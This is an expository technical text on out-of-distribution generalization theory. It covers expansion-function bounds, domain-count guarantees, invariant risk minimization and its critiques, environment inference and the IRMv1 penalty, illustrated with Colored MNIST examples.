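Class-conditional matching is an all-or-nothing condition, and features computed from real images almost never have exactly the same distribution in two domains. In *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) instead measure how much a feature varies across the source domains, then ask how much more it could vary when the unseen domains are included. They assume that every class is equally common in every domain, and note that unequal class frequencies would add a term to their results.

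### Variation and informativeness

Both measures need a distance $\rho$ between two distributions. The upper bounds use total variation, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The variation of a feature $\phi$ across a set of domains $\mathcal{E}$ is

$$\mathcal{V}(\phi, \mathcal{E}) = \max_{y} \sup_{e, e' \in \mathcal{E}} \rho\left(P(\phi^e \mid y),\, P(\phi^{e'} \mid y)\right)$$

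where $\phi^e$ is short for $\phi(X^e)$. To compute it, take one class, compare the feature's distribution in every pair of domains, and keep the largest distance over all pairs and classes. A feature with zero variation satisfies class-conditional matching.

With $K$ classes, the informativeness of the feature is

$$\mathcal{I}(\phi, \mathcal{E}) = \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{y \neq y'} \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \rho\left(P(\phi^e \mid y),\, P(\phi^e \mid y')\right)$$

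For each pair of classes, this takes the domain in which the feature separates the two classes worst, and then averages over the pairs.

In Colored MNIST, the variation of colour is 0.1 across the two source domains and 0.8 once the target is included. These are the largest differences between domains in the share of red images among those with label 1. Colour separates the labels worst in the first source domain, where 80% of the images with label 1 and 20% of those with label 0 are red. Its informativeness is the difference between these shares, 0.6. The figures for shape assume that the two digit groups are equally common.

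| Feature | Informativeness, sources | Variation, sources | Variation, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Shape | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Colour is the more informative feature on the source data, so only its variation counts against it.

### The expansion function

Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{avail}}$ be the source domains and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ the source and unseen domains together. An expansion function $s$ maps a feature's variation across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{avail}}$ to an upper bound on its variation across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. It must be increasing, with $s(x) \ge x$ because adding domains never lowers the variation. It must also satisfy $s(0) = 0$ and approach 0 as $x$ does, so that a feature that varies little across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{avail}}$ also varies little across $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

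Ye and colleagues call a problem learnable if there are an expansion function $s$ and a threshold $\delta$ such that

$$\mathcal{V}(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}) \le s\left(\mathcal{V}(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{\text{avail}})\right) \quad \text{for every feature } \phi \text{ with } \mathcal{I}(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{\text{avail}}) \ge \delta$$

The threshold has to be low enough for some features to pass, or the condition would hold trivially.

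For Colored MNIST, they derive the function exactly. It multiplies the source variation by the ratio of the widest difference in the colour disagreement rate over all domains to the widest difference over the source domains. The rates are 0.2 and 0.1 in the sources and 0.9 in the target, so the ratio is 0.8/0.1 and $s(x) = 8x$. This agrees with the table, where the variation of colour grows from 0.1 to 0.8.

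The easiest case is ordinary supervised learning, where all domains are identical. No feature varies between them, so $s(x) = x$ works even with $\delta = 0$.

At the other extreme, Ye and colleagues describe a version of Colored MNIST in which all source images labelled 0 have red backgrounds and all those labelled 1 have blue ones, while the unseen domains reverse the colours. Colour has zero variation across the sources and a variation of 1 across all domains. No expansion function can bound this change, since $s(0)$ must be 0. Raising $\delta$ does not exclude colour, because colour has the highest possible informativeness. The source data fit digit recognition and colour recognition equally well, so a user would need prior knowledge to identify the intended task.

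If colour disagrees with the label at the same rate in every source domain but at a different rate in other domains, the problem is just as unlearnable, because colour's variation across the source domains is again zero.

The definition includes informativeness to exclude features that are stable but useless. Suppose a corner pixel is black in every source image and white in every target image. Its variation rises from 0 to 1 when the target images are included, so without a threshold the pixel would make the problem unlearnable, even though no classifier needs it. Any $\delta$ above 0 excludes it. But a trained network may still respond to the pixel, since training on the source images doesn't penalise this. A guarantee about a whole network therefore has to deal with uninformative features in some other way.

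### From variation to error

The bounds concern the gap between a predictor's worst-domain risk over all domains and its worst-domain risk over the source domains:

$$\text{err}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f) - \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{avail}}} R^e(f)$$

When a classifier uses a single feature, its error rate among examples with label $y$ is the probability that the feature takes a value that the classifier assigns to another label. Total variation limits how much this probability can change between domains, so the gap in error rate is at most $s(\mathcal{V}(\phi, \mathcal{E}_{\text{avail}}))$. In Colored MNIST, the limit for the colour classifier is 0.8. The actual gap is 0.7, because the error rate rises from 0.2 in the worse source domain to 0.9 in the target.

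A network combines many features, and a combination can vary between domains even if its parts do not. Suppose two features are each −1 or 1 equally often in every class, but are always equal to each other in one domain and always opposite in the other. Each feature has zero variation, but their sum is −2 or 2 in the first domain and always 0 in the second, so its variation is 1. (The paper's own example does not work, because one of its two features changes sign between domains among examples with the same label.) Ye and colleagues therefore use $\mathcal{V}^{\sup}$, the largest variation of any weighted sum of the features whose squared weights add up to 1, and $\mathcal{I}^{\inf}$, the lowest informativeness of any such sum.

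Their main bound covers any classifier on top of $d$ features:

$$\text{err}(f) \le O\left(s\left(\mathcal{V}^{\sup}(h, \mathcal{E}_{\text{avail}})\right)^{\frac{\alpha^2}{(\alpha+d)^2}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is the list of features, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the tails of their distribution, and of its Fourier transform, die away. The proof has three main steps:

1. The gap is at most a constant times the distance between the joint distributions of the $d$ features in two domains.
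2. Ye and colleagues cut off the far tails of these distributions and the high frequencies of their Fourier transforms. The conditions on $\alpha$ keep the part they cut off small.
3. They reconstruct the rest from the distributions of weighted sums, whose variation is at most $s(\mathcal{V}^{\sup})$. The small differences accumulate over a $d$-dimensional region, so the total grows with the dimension.

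Balancing the cut-offs against the accumulated differences gives the exponent, which is 4/100, or 0.04, when $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 8$. If $s$ is 0.01, which would mean an almost perfectly stable representation, the factor in the bound is $0.01^{0.04}$, or about 0.83. Reducing it to 0.5 would require an $s$ of about 0.00000003. The networks in the paper's experiments have 2,048 features, so with $\alpha = 2$ and $s = 0.01$ the factor would be 0.999996.

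Ye and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ can be much larger than $d$ for normally distributed features, which brings the exponent close to 1. But a larger $\alpha$ also increases the constant hidden in the $O$. For eight independent standard normal features, the constant in their proof is about 1,000 times the maximum loss at $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = 80$, the factor falls to 0.02, but the constant is about 10 trillion times the maximum loss. The gap cannot exceed the maximum loss, so the bound is uninformative in both cases. It does establish that the gap goes to zero as $s$ does.

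A second upper bound is much tighter. It applies when the final classifier is linear, as it is in most networks:

$$\text{err}(f) \le O\left(s\left(\mathcal{V}^{\sup}(h, \mathcal{E}_{\text{avail}})\right)\right)$$

A linear classifier computes each class score as one weighted sum of the features. The variation of that sum limits how much its distribution can change, so the proof does not have to reconstruct a $d$-dimensional distribution. With $s = 0.01$, the factor is 0.01 instead of 0.83. The loss must be a sum of bounded terms, one for each class score, as in truncated squared error. This excludes cross-entropy and, with more than two classes, the error rate.

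The lower bound shows that a better proof could not remove the dependence on $s$. For any $\delta$ and any expansion function with moderate growth near zero, Ye and colleagues construct a problem in which the best classifier with variation $\varepsilon$ has a gap of at least a constant times $s(\varepsilon)$. The problem has two features, and the first has the same relation to the label in all four domains. Among examples with label 1, the second feature averages $-a$ and $a$ in the two source domains and $-\sqrt{k}\,a$ and $\sqrt{k}\,a$ in the two unseen ones. A classifier that gives any weight to the second feature loses accuracy when these averages move further from zero.

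This result holds for a specially constructed problem, so it does not imply that a given real problem has a gap of that size. It also uses a different distance, the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. The upper and lower bounds therefore do not combine into one estimate of the gap.

### Estimating the expansion function on Office-Home

Ye and colleagues tested whether real problems have an expansion function using Office-Home, which contains about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object. Its four domains are artistic pictures, clip art, product pictures and photographs. They trained thousands of networks with more than five algorithms and took about two million features from them. For each feature, they computed the variation across the source domains and the variation across all four domains, and plotted the second against the first. On this plot, an expansion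 function is a curve that lies above all the points and falls to zero at the origin.

With $\delta = 0$, they found no such curve, because some uninformative features varied little across the sources but a lot across all domains. From $\delta = 0.15$ upwards, they could draw one, and it flattened as $\delta$ rose.

A flatter curve gives a tighter bound for the same source variation, but a higher threshold also requires more informative features. A network may meet that requirement with features specific to its source domains, which raises its variation $\varepsilon$, so $s(\varepsilon)$ can go up or down. Ye and colleagues see this trade-off as the essence of model selection, and their selection score increases with validation accuracy and decreases with variation.

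The plot is weaker evidence for learnability than it may seem. With finitely many points, one can always draw a curve that drops to zero to the left of the smallest nonzero variation, so whether a function "exists" depends on how the reader extends the pattern towards the origin, where the data are least reliable. Office-Home has on average about 60 images per class and domain, and the variation is a maximum over 65 classes, so sampling noise would give even a perfectly stable feature a clearly positive variation.

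The threshold also excludes features that are useful for classification. A feature that detects one class perfectly, and has the same distribution for the other 64, separates 64 of the 2,080 pairs of classes, so its informativeness is only 0.03.

A more serious problem is that both upper bounds require learnability with $\delta$ equal to $\mathcal{I}^{\inf}$, the informativeness of the least informative weighted sum of the features. If two features are equally good noisy readings of the label, their difference may contain no information about it, which makes $\mathcal{I}^{\inf}$ equal to 0. This is hard to avoid in a large representation. For instance, if the features are normally distributed with the same covariance in every class, $\mathcal{I}^{\inf}$ is 0 whenever there are at least as many features as classes. The bounds would then need an expansion function at $\delta = 0$, where Ye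 and colleagues found none.

### The unseen domains determine the expansion function

The estimate for Office-Home used labelled data from all four domains. A user with an unlabelled target cannot repeat it, and no amount of source data can replace the missing labels. In Colored MNIST, for example, the same source data, with rates of 0.2 and 0.1, would give $s(x) = x$ for a target rate of 0.15 and $s(x) = 2x$ for a target rate of 0.3, instead of the $8x$ above.

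The user could hold out a source domain and measure how much the variation between domains grows when it is added back. This gives an expansion function for going from some source domains to the others, which may not resemble going from the source domains to the target. The method also needs at least three source domains, because holding out one of two leaves a single domain and so no variation between domains to expand.

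The missing function can change which model a user should prefer. Suppose two models each use a single feature. Model A has a worst source error of 10% and a variation of 0.05, while model B has a worst source error of 20% and a variation of 0.02. The table shows the highest error that the single-feature argument allows for each model, which is the source error plus $s(\mathcal{V})$.

| Expansion function | Limit for model A | Limit for model B |
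|---|---|---|
| $s(x) = 2x$ | 20% | 24% |
| $s(x) = 8x$ | 50% | 36% |

If two models have the same source error, the limit is lower for the one with less variation, whatever $s$ is. When the more accurate model has more variation, the user has to guess how steep $s$ is to choose between them.

Ye and colleagues describe the expansion function as unknown, and *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) lists estimating it among the practical difficulties of their approach. Other researchers have adopted the definition without solving this problem. *HYPO* (2024) uses the bounds to argue for training that reduces variation within each class, and *MiraGe* (2025) makes the same argument for detecting AI-generated images. The argument requires only that a suitable $s$ exists, which is enough to justify reducing variation but not to predict the error in a new domain.

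Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, object that the usual distance-based bounds compare distributions but leave out properties of the learned solution, such as its sharpness. Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly.

### Guarantees for randomly drawn domains

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) replace the expansion function with the assumption that source domains and future target domains are independent draws from one distribution over domains. They also assume that at least one available classifier has reasonably low error in every domain. Apart from that, the domains need not resemble each other.

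Their learner picks the classifier whose largest error over the source domains is smallest. Ordinary ERM may not, because it minimises the average error. If one classifier has an error of 30% in every domain and another has 0% in half of them and 50% in the rest, ERM picks the second because its average is 25%.

The number of source domains that the learner needs depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension, $D$. This is the size of the largest set of domains that the available classifiers can split in every possible way. For each subset, some classifier must have an error clearly below a chosen level $\tau$ on that subset and above $\tau$ on the rest of the set. Splitting $D$ domains in every way takes $2^D$ classifiers, so with only a colour classifier and a shape classifier, $D$ is at most 1. With $n$ source domains, the share of future domains in which the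 chosen classifier has an error above $\tau$ is, with probability at least $1 - \eta$, at most

$$O\left(\frac{D \log^2 n + \log(1/\eta)}{n}\right)$$

This nearly matches a lower bound for a slightly larger family of domains and a somewhat stricter error level, so no algorithm could do much better in general. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a share of 5% with $D = 5$ would take about 100 source domains, while Office-Home has four domains in total.

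In Colored MNIST, the same learner would choose the colour classifier, because its largest source error is 20%, compared with 25% for the shape classifier. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which gives no useful bound with only two source domains. Even with many source domains, the guarantee covers most future domains but not all. If colour reverses in one domain out of a thousand, a classifier can still satisfy the guarantee even though its risk in that domain, and therefore its worst-domain risk, is 0.9 or more.

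Other results also depend on the number of domains. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) derives how many source domains, and how many examples from each, are enough for any distribution over domains. The bounds in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) become tight as both numbers go to infinity.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, criticise the bound of Ye and colleagues as hard to interpret and of little practical use. Their own bound limits the average risk over randomly drawn domains, and assumes that the same features have the same label everywhere. It includes terms of the form

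$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{m \cdot \text{Inv}^2 \cdot K}}$$

where $m$ is the number of source domains, $\delta$ is now a probability of failure and $K$ measures the curvature of the representation space. $\text{Inv}$ is larger when the domains' feature distributions are closer to their common average. If $\text{Inv}$ and $K$ are both 1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, this term is about 2.2 with three source domains, although the loss never exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,500 source domains. And $\text{Inv}$ depends on the most unusual of the possible target domains, so source data cannot determine it any more than they can determine $s$.

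In their experiments, Wang and colleagues usually found a smaller gap between target and source error when they increased the curvature, but not when the target was the photographs in PACS, another image collection. A model that fits its source data poorly can also have a small gap, so a smaller gap does not always mean a more accurate model.

A user can sometimes ensure that the assumption of random sampling holds. For example, a health authority could choose its source hospitals at random from all the hospitals where it plans to use the model. More often, the sources are whichever hospitals agreed to share their data, and these may differ systematically from the rest. *Rural Readiness* (2026) studies a setting in which an adversary chooses the domains instead.

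## Checking whether the source domains can reveal the invariance

Some collections of source domains contain no information about which features are stable. Suppose we pool the two source domains of Colored MNIST and split the images randomly into two halves. Colour then disagrees with the label about 15% of the time in each half. With 25,000 images per half, the two rates typically differ by around 0.3 percentage points by chance, compared with 10 points between the original domains. Colour looks as stable as shape and is more accurate, so a search for the most accurate invariant predictor will keep colour.

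Arjovsky and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake. Splitting a dataset on a recorded variable produces domains that differ, but it can destroy the invariance the user is looking for. Suppose the user puts the red images in one domain and the green ones in the other. In the pooled data, 75% of the digits from 5 to 9 have label 1. The share is 94% among the red ones and 35% among the green ones, so shape does not satisfy mean invariance. This happens because the label influences colour, so an image's colour carries information about its label that its shape does not. Colour satisfies mean invariance, but only trivially, because no colour occurs in both domains.

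Splitting the images by the person who wrote the digit would be safe, provided the writer affects the label only through the shape. Time order can also provide a safe split. In a simulation in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017), the distribution changed at two known points. Splitting the data there identified a true cause in roughly 20% of the repetitions. Cutting the longest segment into smaller pieces raised this share considerably. The pieces all had the same distribution, but the extra cuts gave more weight to the difference between that segment and the first one.

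### How many domains the linear theorem requires

Arjovsky and colleagues call their method invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Among the predictors whose classifier is optimal in every source domain, it looks for the one with the lowest total source risk. Such a predictor could still fail in the target, so they ask when invariance across the source domains implies invariance across all domains. Their theorem covers a linear model:

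$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

$Z_1$ holds the stable features, and the noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of them. $Z_2$ holds the spurious features, which can depend on $Z_1$ and on the noise in any way. The user sees only the $d$ inputs $X$, a linear mixture from which $Z_1$ can be recovered.

Let the representation have rank $r$, which means that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs. If it has a shared optimal classifier across the source domains, the same classifier is optimal in every domain, provided that the source domains lie in "linear general position". This requires more than

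$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

source domains. It also requires that, for every nonzero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e]$ from the different domains span more than $d - r$ dimensions.

Let $x$ be the difference between a candidate's weights on the inputs and those of the correct stable predictor. The vector above is half the gradient of the candidate's squared error in domain $e$. If the candidate's classifier is optimal in that domain, no change within the representation can reduce the error, so the gradient must lie in the space of directions that the representation discards. That space has only $d - r$ dimensions. Gradients that span more than $d - r$ dimensions cannot all lie in it, so $x$ must be zero and the candidate is the stable predictor. The additional $d/r$ domains ensure that the condition holds for every $x$ at once.

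With 10 inputs, the threshold is 7 domains for a representation of rank $r = 5$ and 19 for $r = 1$. A representation that keeps more of the input needs fewer domains. A 28 by 28 grey image has $d = 784$, so a representation of rank 10 would need more than 852 domains. Few users have data from that many hospitals, and a linear function of the pixels would be a poor diagnostic tool.

The threshold is sufficient but not always necessary. In the earlier example with one cause and one effect, $d$ is 2, so the formula asks for more than 3 domains when $r = 1$. Two are enough. If a predictor has weight $a$ on the cause and $b$ on the effect, no rescaling of it can reduce its squared error in a domain only if

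$$\sigma^2\left(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\right) + b^2 = 0$$

This can hold at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $b = 0$ and $a$ is 1 or 0. Setting $a = 1$ gives the causal predictor, while $a = 0$ always predicts zero. Arjovsky and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 inputs and three source domains, although the formula gives 12 for $r = 10$, and found that IRM usually estimated the causal weights far more accurately than ERM. They could not prove a comparable theorem for non-linear representations.

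### What happens below the threshold

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the theorem does not connect the rank $r$ to what IRM minimises, and that it leaves open what IRM learns from fewer domains. They study a classification model in which the label $y$ is 1 or −1, with the same class frequencies in every domain. Each feature is its average for the label plus normal noise:

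$$\text{stable features} = y\,\mu_c + \sigma_c\,\varepsilon_c, \qquad \text{spurious features} = y\,\mu_e + \sigma_e\,\varepsilon_e$$

The entries of $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_e$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The parameters $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every domain, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ depend on the domain. There are $d_e$ spurious features. The user sees only the input, which a fixed function $f$ computes from all the features. In principle, the features can be recovered from the input. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each of $E$ source domains.

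If $f$ is linear, then except in some degenerate cases, IRM's solution is the best predictor based on the stable features when the number of source domains $E$ exceeds the number of spurious features $d_e$. With five spurious features, this requires at least six domains. When $E \le d_e$ and the domains' means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower source risk than the best stable predictor.

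An example with two spurious features and two source domains shows how this happens. Let the noise variance be 1, and let the features' means for label 1 be (2, 1) in the first domain and (1, 2) in the second. The best weight for a single feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, so the first feature's best weight is 4 in one domain and 2 in the other. But the sum of the two features has mean 3 and variance 2 in both domains, so its best weight is 3 in both, and it also satisfies class-conditional matching. If the labels are balanced, the sum classifies 98% of examples correctly in each source domain, compared with 84% for a stable feature with mean 1 and variance 1. In a target domain where both spurious features' means change sign, the sum classifies only 2% correctly.

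A third source domain with means (1, 1) would show that the sum is unstable, because its best weight there is 2. Each source domain adds one equation that the $d_e$ adjustable weights must satisfy for a combination to look stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have many more spurious features than there are source domains. They also show that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy IRM's condition and beat the stable predictor in every source domain where the spurious signal is strong enough, as the sum does here.

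The threshold applies when the domains vary in unrelated directions. If the second domain's means were (4, 2), double those of the first, no informative combination of the two features would have the same best weight in both. Two domains can therefore be enough when the spurious relations only strengthen or weaken together.

For non-linear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant on the source data and behaves like ERM elsewhere. For each label in each source domain, they draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all of the corresponding examples. The predictor uses only stable features inside the balls and all features outside them. With 100 spurious features and a suitable radius, fewer than four source examples in a million fall outside, so the penalty for violating invariance is close to zero. In a target far from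 the balls, nearly all predictions match those of ERM. If the spurious relations there are reversed and strong enough, the error rate can exceed 97%.

They conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting, since ERM already does well on targets that resemble the sources. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and would score well on the training objective, but not that training would find it. The construction also relies on the network behaving differently on inputs unlike those in the source domains. Colored MNIST has no such inputs, because every combination of colour and digit in the target already occurs in the sources.

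### Fewer domains under stronger assumptions

Lu and colleagues obtain a guarantee for non-linear models by assuming more about the hidden features. The process that turns these features into inputs must be the same in every domain and lose no information, apart from the effect of some noise. The features must also follow an exponential-family distribution, such as the normal distribution, given the label and the domain. If $k$ parameters describe this distribution, $k + 1$ sufficiently different combinations of label and domain are enough to recover the features, up to their order and a simple transformation of each. Independence tests then identify the direct causes of the label.

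Because the proof counts combinations of domain and class, more classes can partly make up for fewer domains. Ten hidden features require a $k$ of at least 20, and therefore at least 21 combinations. Three domains with seven classes each would be enough, while a problem with two classes would need 11 domains. With enough classes, the features can be recovered without domain labels.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and Lu and colleagues' simulations give it limited support. With two source domains and a non-linear mixture, their method had a squared error of 28 in the target domain, compared with 150 for IRM and 221 for ERM. But the label has a variance of 1 in this simulation, so always predicting zero would have given an error of about 1.

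### When invariance gives no gain over ERM

Even with enough domains, training for invariance helps only under some kinds of shift. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compare how many examples ERM and IRM need when the set of candidate predictors is finite and IRM's constraint has a small slack $\epsilon$.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the average label given the whole input does not. As the data grow, ERM and IRM then approach the same predictor, which is also the best one for the worst domain. The theory's bound on how many examples are sufficient is never smaller for IRM than for ERM. IRM's bound is the larger of two terms, one nearly identical to ERM's bound and the other accounting for the examples needed to estimate the constraint.

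When the inputs include effects of the label, or a hidden variable influences both a feature and the label, ERM stays biased however many examples it has in the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study. In the same models, IRM gets within a distance on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right predictor using on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many examples. The number of domains IRM needs also grows quickly, on the order of $n^p$ for $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$, or about 100 domains for 10 inputs and degree 2.

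Ahuja and colleagues tested IRM and ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better than ERM on the three where colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. ERM did poorly on these however much data it had. Neither method clearly won on the fourth, where the correlation between colour and label came from how the images were selected, but the shift was still a covariate shift. They note that many human-labelled datasets may contain no effects of the label, so this last case may be common.

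### Inferring domains from a model's errors

Many datasets arrive without domain labels. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to recover useful domains from the errors of an ordinary model:

1. Train a reference model, for example with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two domains, and adjust these probabilities until the reference model violates invariance as strongly as possible.
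3. Train a new model on the inferred domains with IRM or another method that uses domain labels.

In Colored MNIST, ERM relies mostly on colour, so the split that violates invariance most strongly puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one domain and the rest in the other. Colour then disagrees with the label in 0% of images in the first domain and 100% in the second, a much larger contrast than the 20% and 10% in the original domains. Shape still predicts the label with 75% accuracy in both, because step 3 of the construction flips the colour independently of the digit.

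This requires a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues prove their result only for a model that uses nothing else, but the method can still work when the model uses a mixture of features. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species, it improved accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 18% relative to ERM. They also point out that putting all the examples with one label in one domain and the rest in the other violates mean invariance as much as possible. That split would be useless, since every noisy feature would violate invariance along with the spurious one.

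### Why pooled data cannot identify the domains

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that no method can find the stable features from inputs and labels alone. Their counterexample uses two processes that produce the same pooled data. In the first, as in Colored MNIST, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, and colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second, colour agrees 85% of the time in both domains, and shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

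If the domains are equally large, shape agrees with the label in 75% of the pooled images and colour in 85% under either process. Both agree in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the images, and the other combinations also have the same frequencies under the two processes. A method given only the pooled images must therefore return the same answer for both processes, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Lin and colleagues extend the argument to any pooled distribution that such a process can generate.

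They then built a dataset, MCOLOR, that follows the second process. In its target domain, shape agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Domain labels | Target accuracy, Colored MNIST | Target accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Method of Creager and colleagues | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

On MCOLOR, the reference model relies on colour, which is now the stable feature. The inferred domains make colour look unstable, so the new model learns shape instead. IRM with the true domain labels succeeds on both datasets.

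The alternative that Lin and colleagues propose needs an additional recorded variable $Z$, such as the time or place of collection. It learns to split the data using $Z$ alone, and picks the split that most exposes the features the model is using. They prove that, in a feature-selection setting and under some further assumptions, two conditions are both sufficient and necessary:

- No split based on $Z$ adds information about the label once the stable features are known.
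- For every spurious feature, some split based on $Z$ changes its relation to the label.

A direct cause or an effect of the label violates the first condition. So does a split that can depend freely on the label or that assigns each example separately, as in Creager and colleagues' method.

Models for classifying land cover from satellite data were trained on data from outside Africa and tested on data from inside it. ERM had 58.3% accuracy, while the new method had 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, which helps to predict land cover directly and so violates the first condition. When the task was to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, the new method's accuracy in the worst test domain rose from 47.6% with one recorded attribute to 67.3% with seven, but IRM had 75.0% with gender as the domain label. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which a smile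 may well influence, so good results do not show that the conditions hold.

More recent work has not removed the need for such information. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, train the penalty weight along with the model. They name insufficient diversity among the source domains as one reason invariance training falls short, and use recorded variables when domain labels are missing. On a smile recognition task, their best variant had 75.6% accuracy in the worst test domain with domain labels and 69.0% without. The method of Creager and colleagues reached 72.4% in the same comparison. On house prices, Wang, Lai and Zhong's variants did better without domain labels than with them, but those labels were only ten-year construction periods chosen by hand.

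For two image datasets, the recorded variables were the average red, green and blue values of each picture. These values are computed from the image, so they add no information beyond the inputs and labels, and the impossibility result still applies. Choosing them means assuming that overall colour separates the data in a useful way.

### Checks before training

A user can first check where the domain labels came from. Splitting the data by hospital, scanner or date is usually reasonable. It is more doubtful to split by whether staff took an X-ray at the bedside, because they may do that more often for patients who are already very ill.

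The next check is whether any relation between features and labels differs between the source domains. If the user can name the feature, comparing rates is enough. In Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images in one source domain and 10% in the other. That difference is about six times its standard error with 1,000 images from each domain, but only 1.4 times with 50 from each, which could easily be chance.

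When the features have no names, the user can train a model on the pooled data, freeze its representation, and fit a separate final classifier for each domain. If these classifiers beat the shared one on held-out data from their own domains, the relation between the representation and the label differs across domains. Unequal class frequencies alone can produce this result, so the user should first reweight the classes to be equally common. Repeating the comparison with shuffled domain labels shows how large a gap would arise by chance.

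A clear gap means that the source domains differ in a way invariance training can use, but there may still be too few domains to expose every spurious feature. The absence of a gap is harder to interpret. It could mean that every feature is stable, in which case ERM is adequate, or that a spurious feature has the same relation to the label in all the sources.

The user should also count the examples of each class in each domain. If a domain contains only label 1, the average label there is 1 for every feature value. Any noisy feature then fails mean invariance, even a stable one, and class-conditional matching is impossible for the missing class. A nearly empty class causes a milder form of the problem. At the NIH's pneumonia rate of 1.2%, 1,000 films would include about 12 cases.

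A user with only one domain cannot make any of these comparisons without a variable that meets the conditions of Lin and colleagues. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports that inferring domains from a model's errors allows invariance training on a single domain of Colored MNIST. This can work in either source domain because colour is more accurate than shape, so the reference model relies on colour. If colour disagreed with the label 30% of the time, the reference model would rely mostly on shape, and training on the inferred domains would favour colour. Without a suitable variable, the user therefore has to decide from subject knowledge which features are stable. ERM is the sensible default if the user lacks that knowledge.

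## Training for invariance and the settings it adds

Invariance training has to search for stable features and fit a classifier to them at the same time. Arjovsky and colleagues first write IRM as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every source domain } e$$

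Training changes the representation thousands of times, and enforcing the constraint exactly would require finding the best classifier in every domain again after each change. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty in their practical method, IRMv1.

### Deriving the penalty

The obvious penalty is the squared distance between the classifier $w$ and the best classifier in each domain. It works poorly even in the earlier example with one cause and one effect. Suppose that, in the domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$, the representation keeps $X_1$ and multiplies $X_2$ by $c$, and the classifier uses only the first feature. At $c = 0$ this classifier is optimal, so the distance is zero. At any other $c$, the best weights are 0.09 and $0.91/c$, and the squared distance is $0.83(1 + 1/c^2)$. This distance falls from 83 at $c = 0.1$ to 1.7 at $c = 1$ and 0.83 at $c = 10$,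 so gradient descent would increase $c$, moving it away from the solution at $c = 0$.

The division by $c$ comes from solving for the best classifier. For squared error, a linear classifier is optimal exactly when $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]w = \mathbb{E}[\phi Y]$, so one can measure how far the two sides differ without solving anything:

$$\left\| \mathbb{E}[\phi \phi^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\phi Y] \right\|^2$$

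In the example this equals $100c^2$, which is smooth and smallest at $c = 0$.

A loophole remains. If training divides every feature by 1,000 and multiplies the classifier's weights by 1,000, the predictions stay the same but the penalty falls by a factor of a million. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing the classifier. They show that for linear classifiers it is enough to let the network output a single number $\Phi(x)$ and fix the classifier at 1. The penalty then becomes the squared derivative of the risk with respect to that fixed multiplier:

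$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right|^2$$

The derivative is zero in a domain when no slight rescaling of the network's outputs would lower the risk there. This form also works with cross-entropy.

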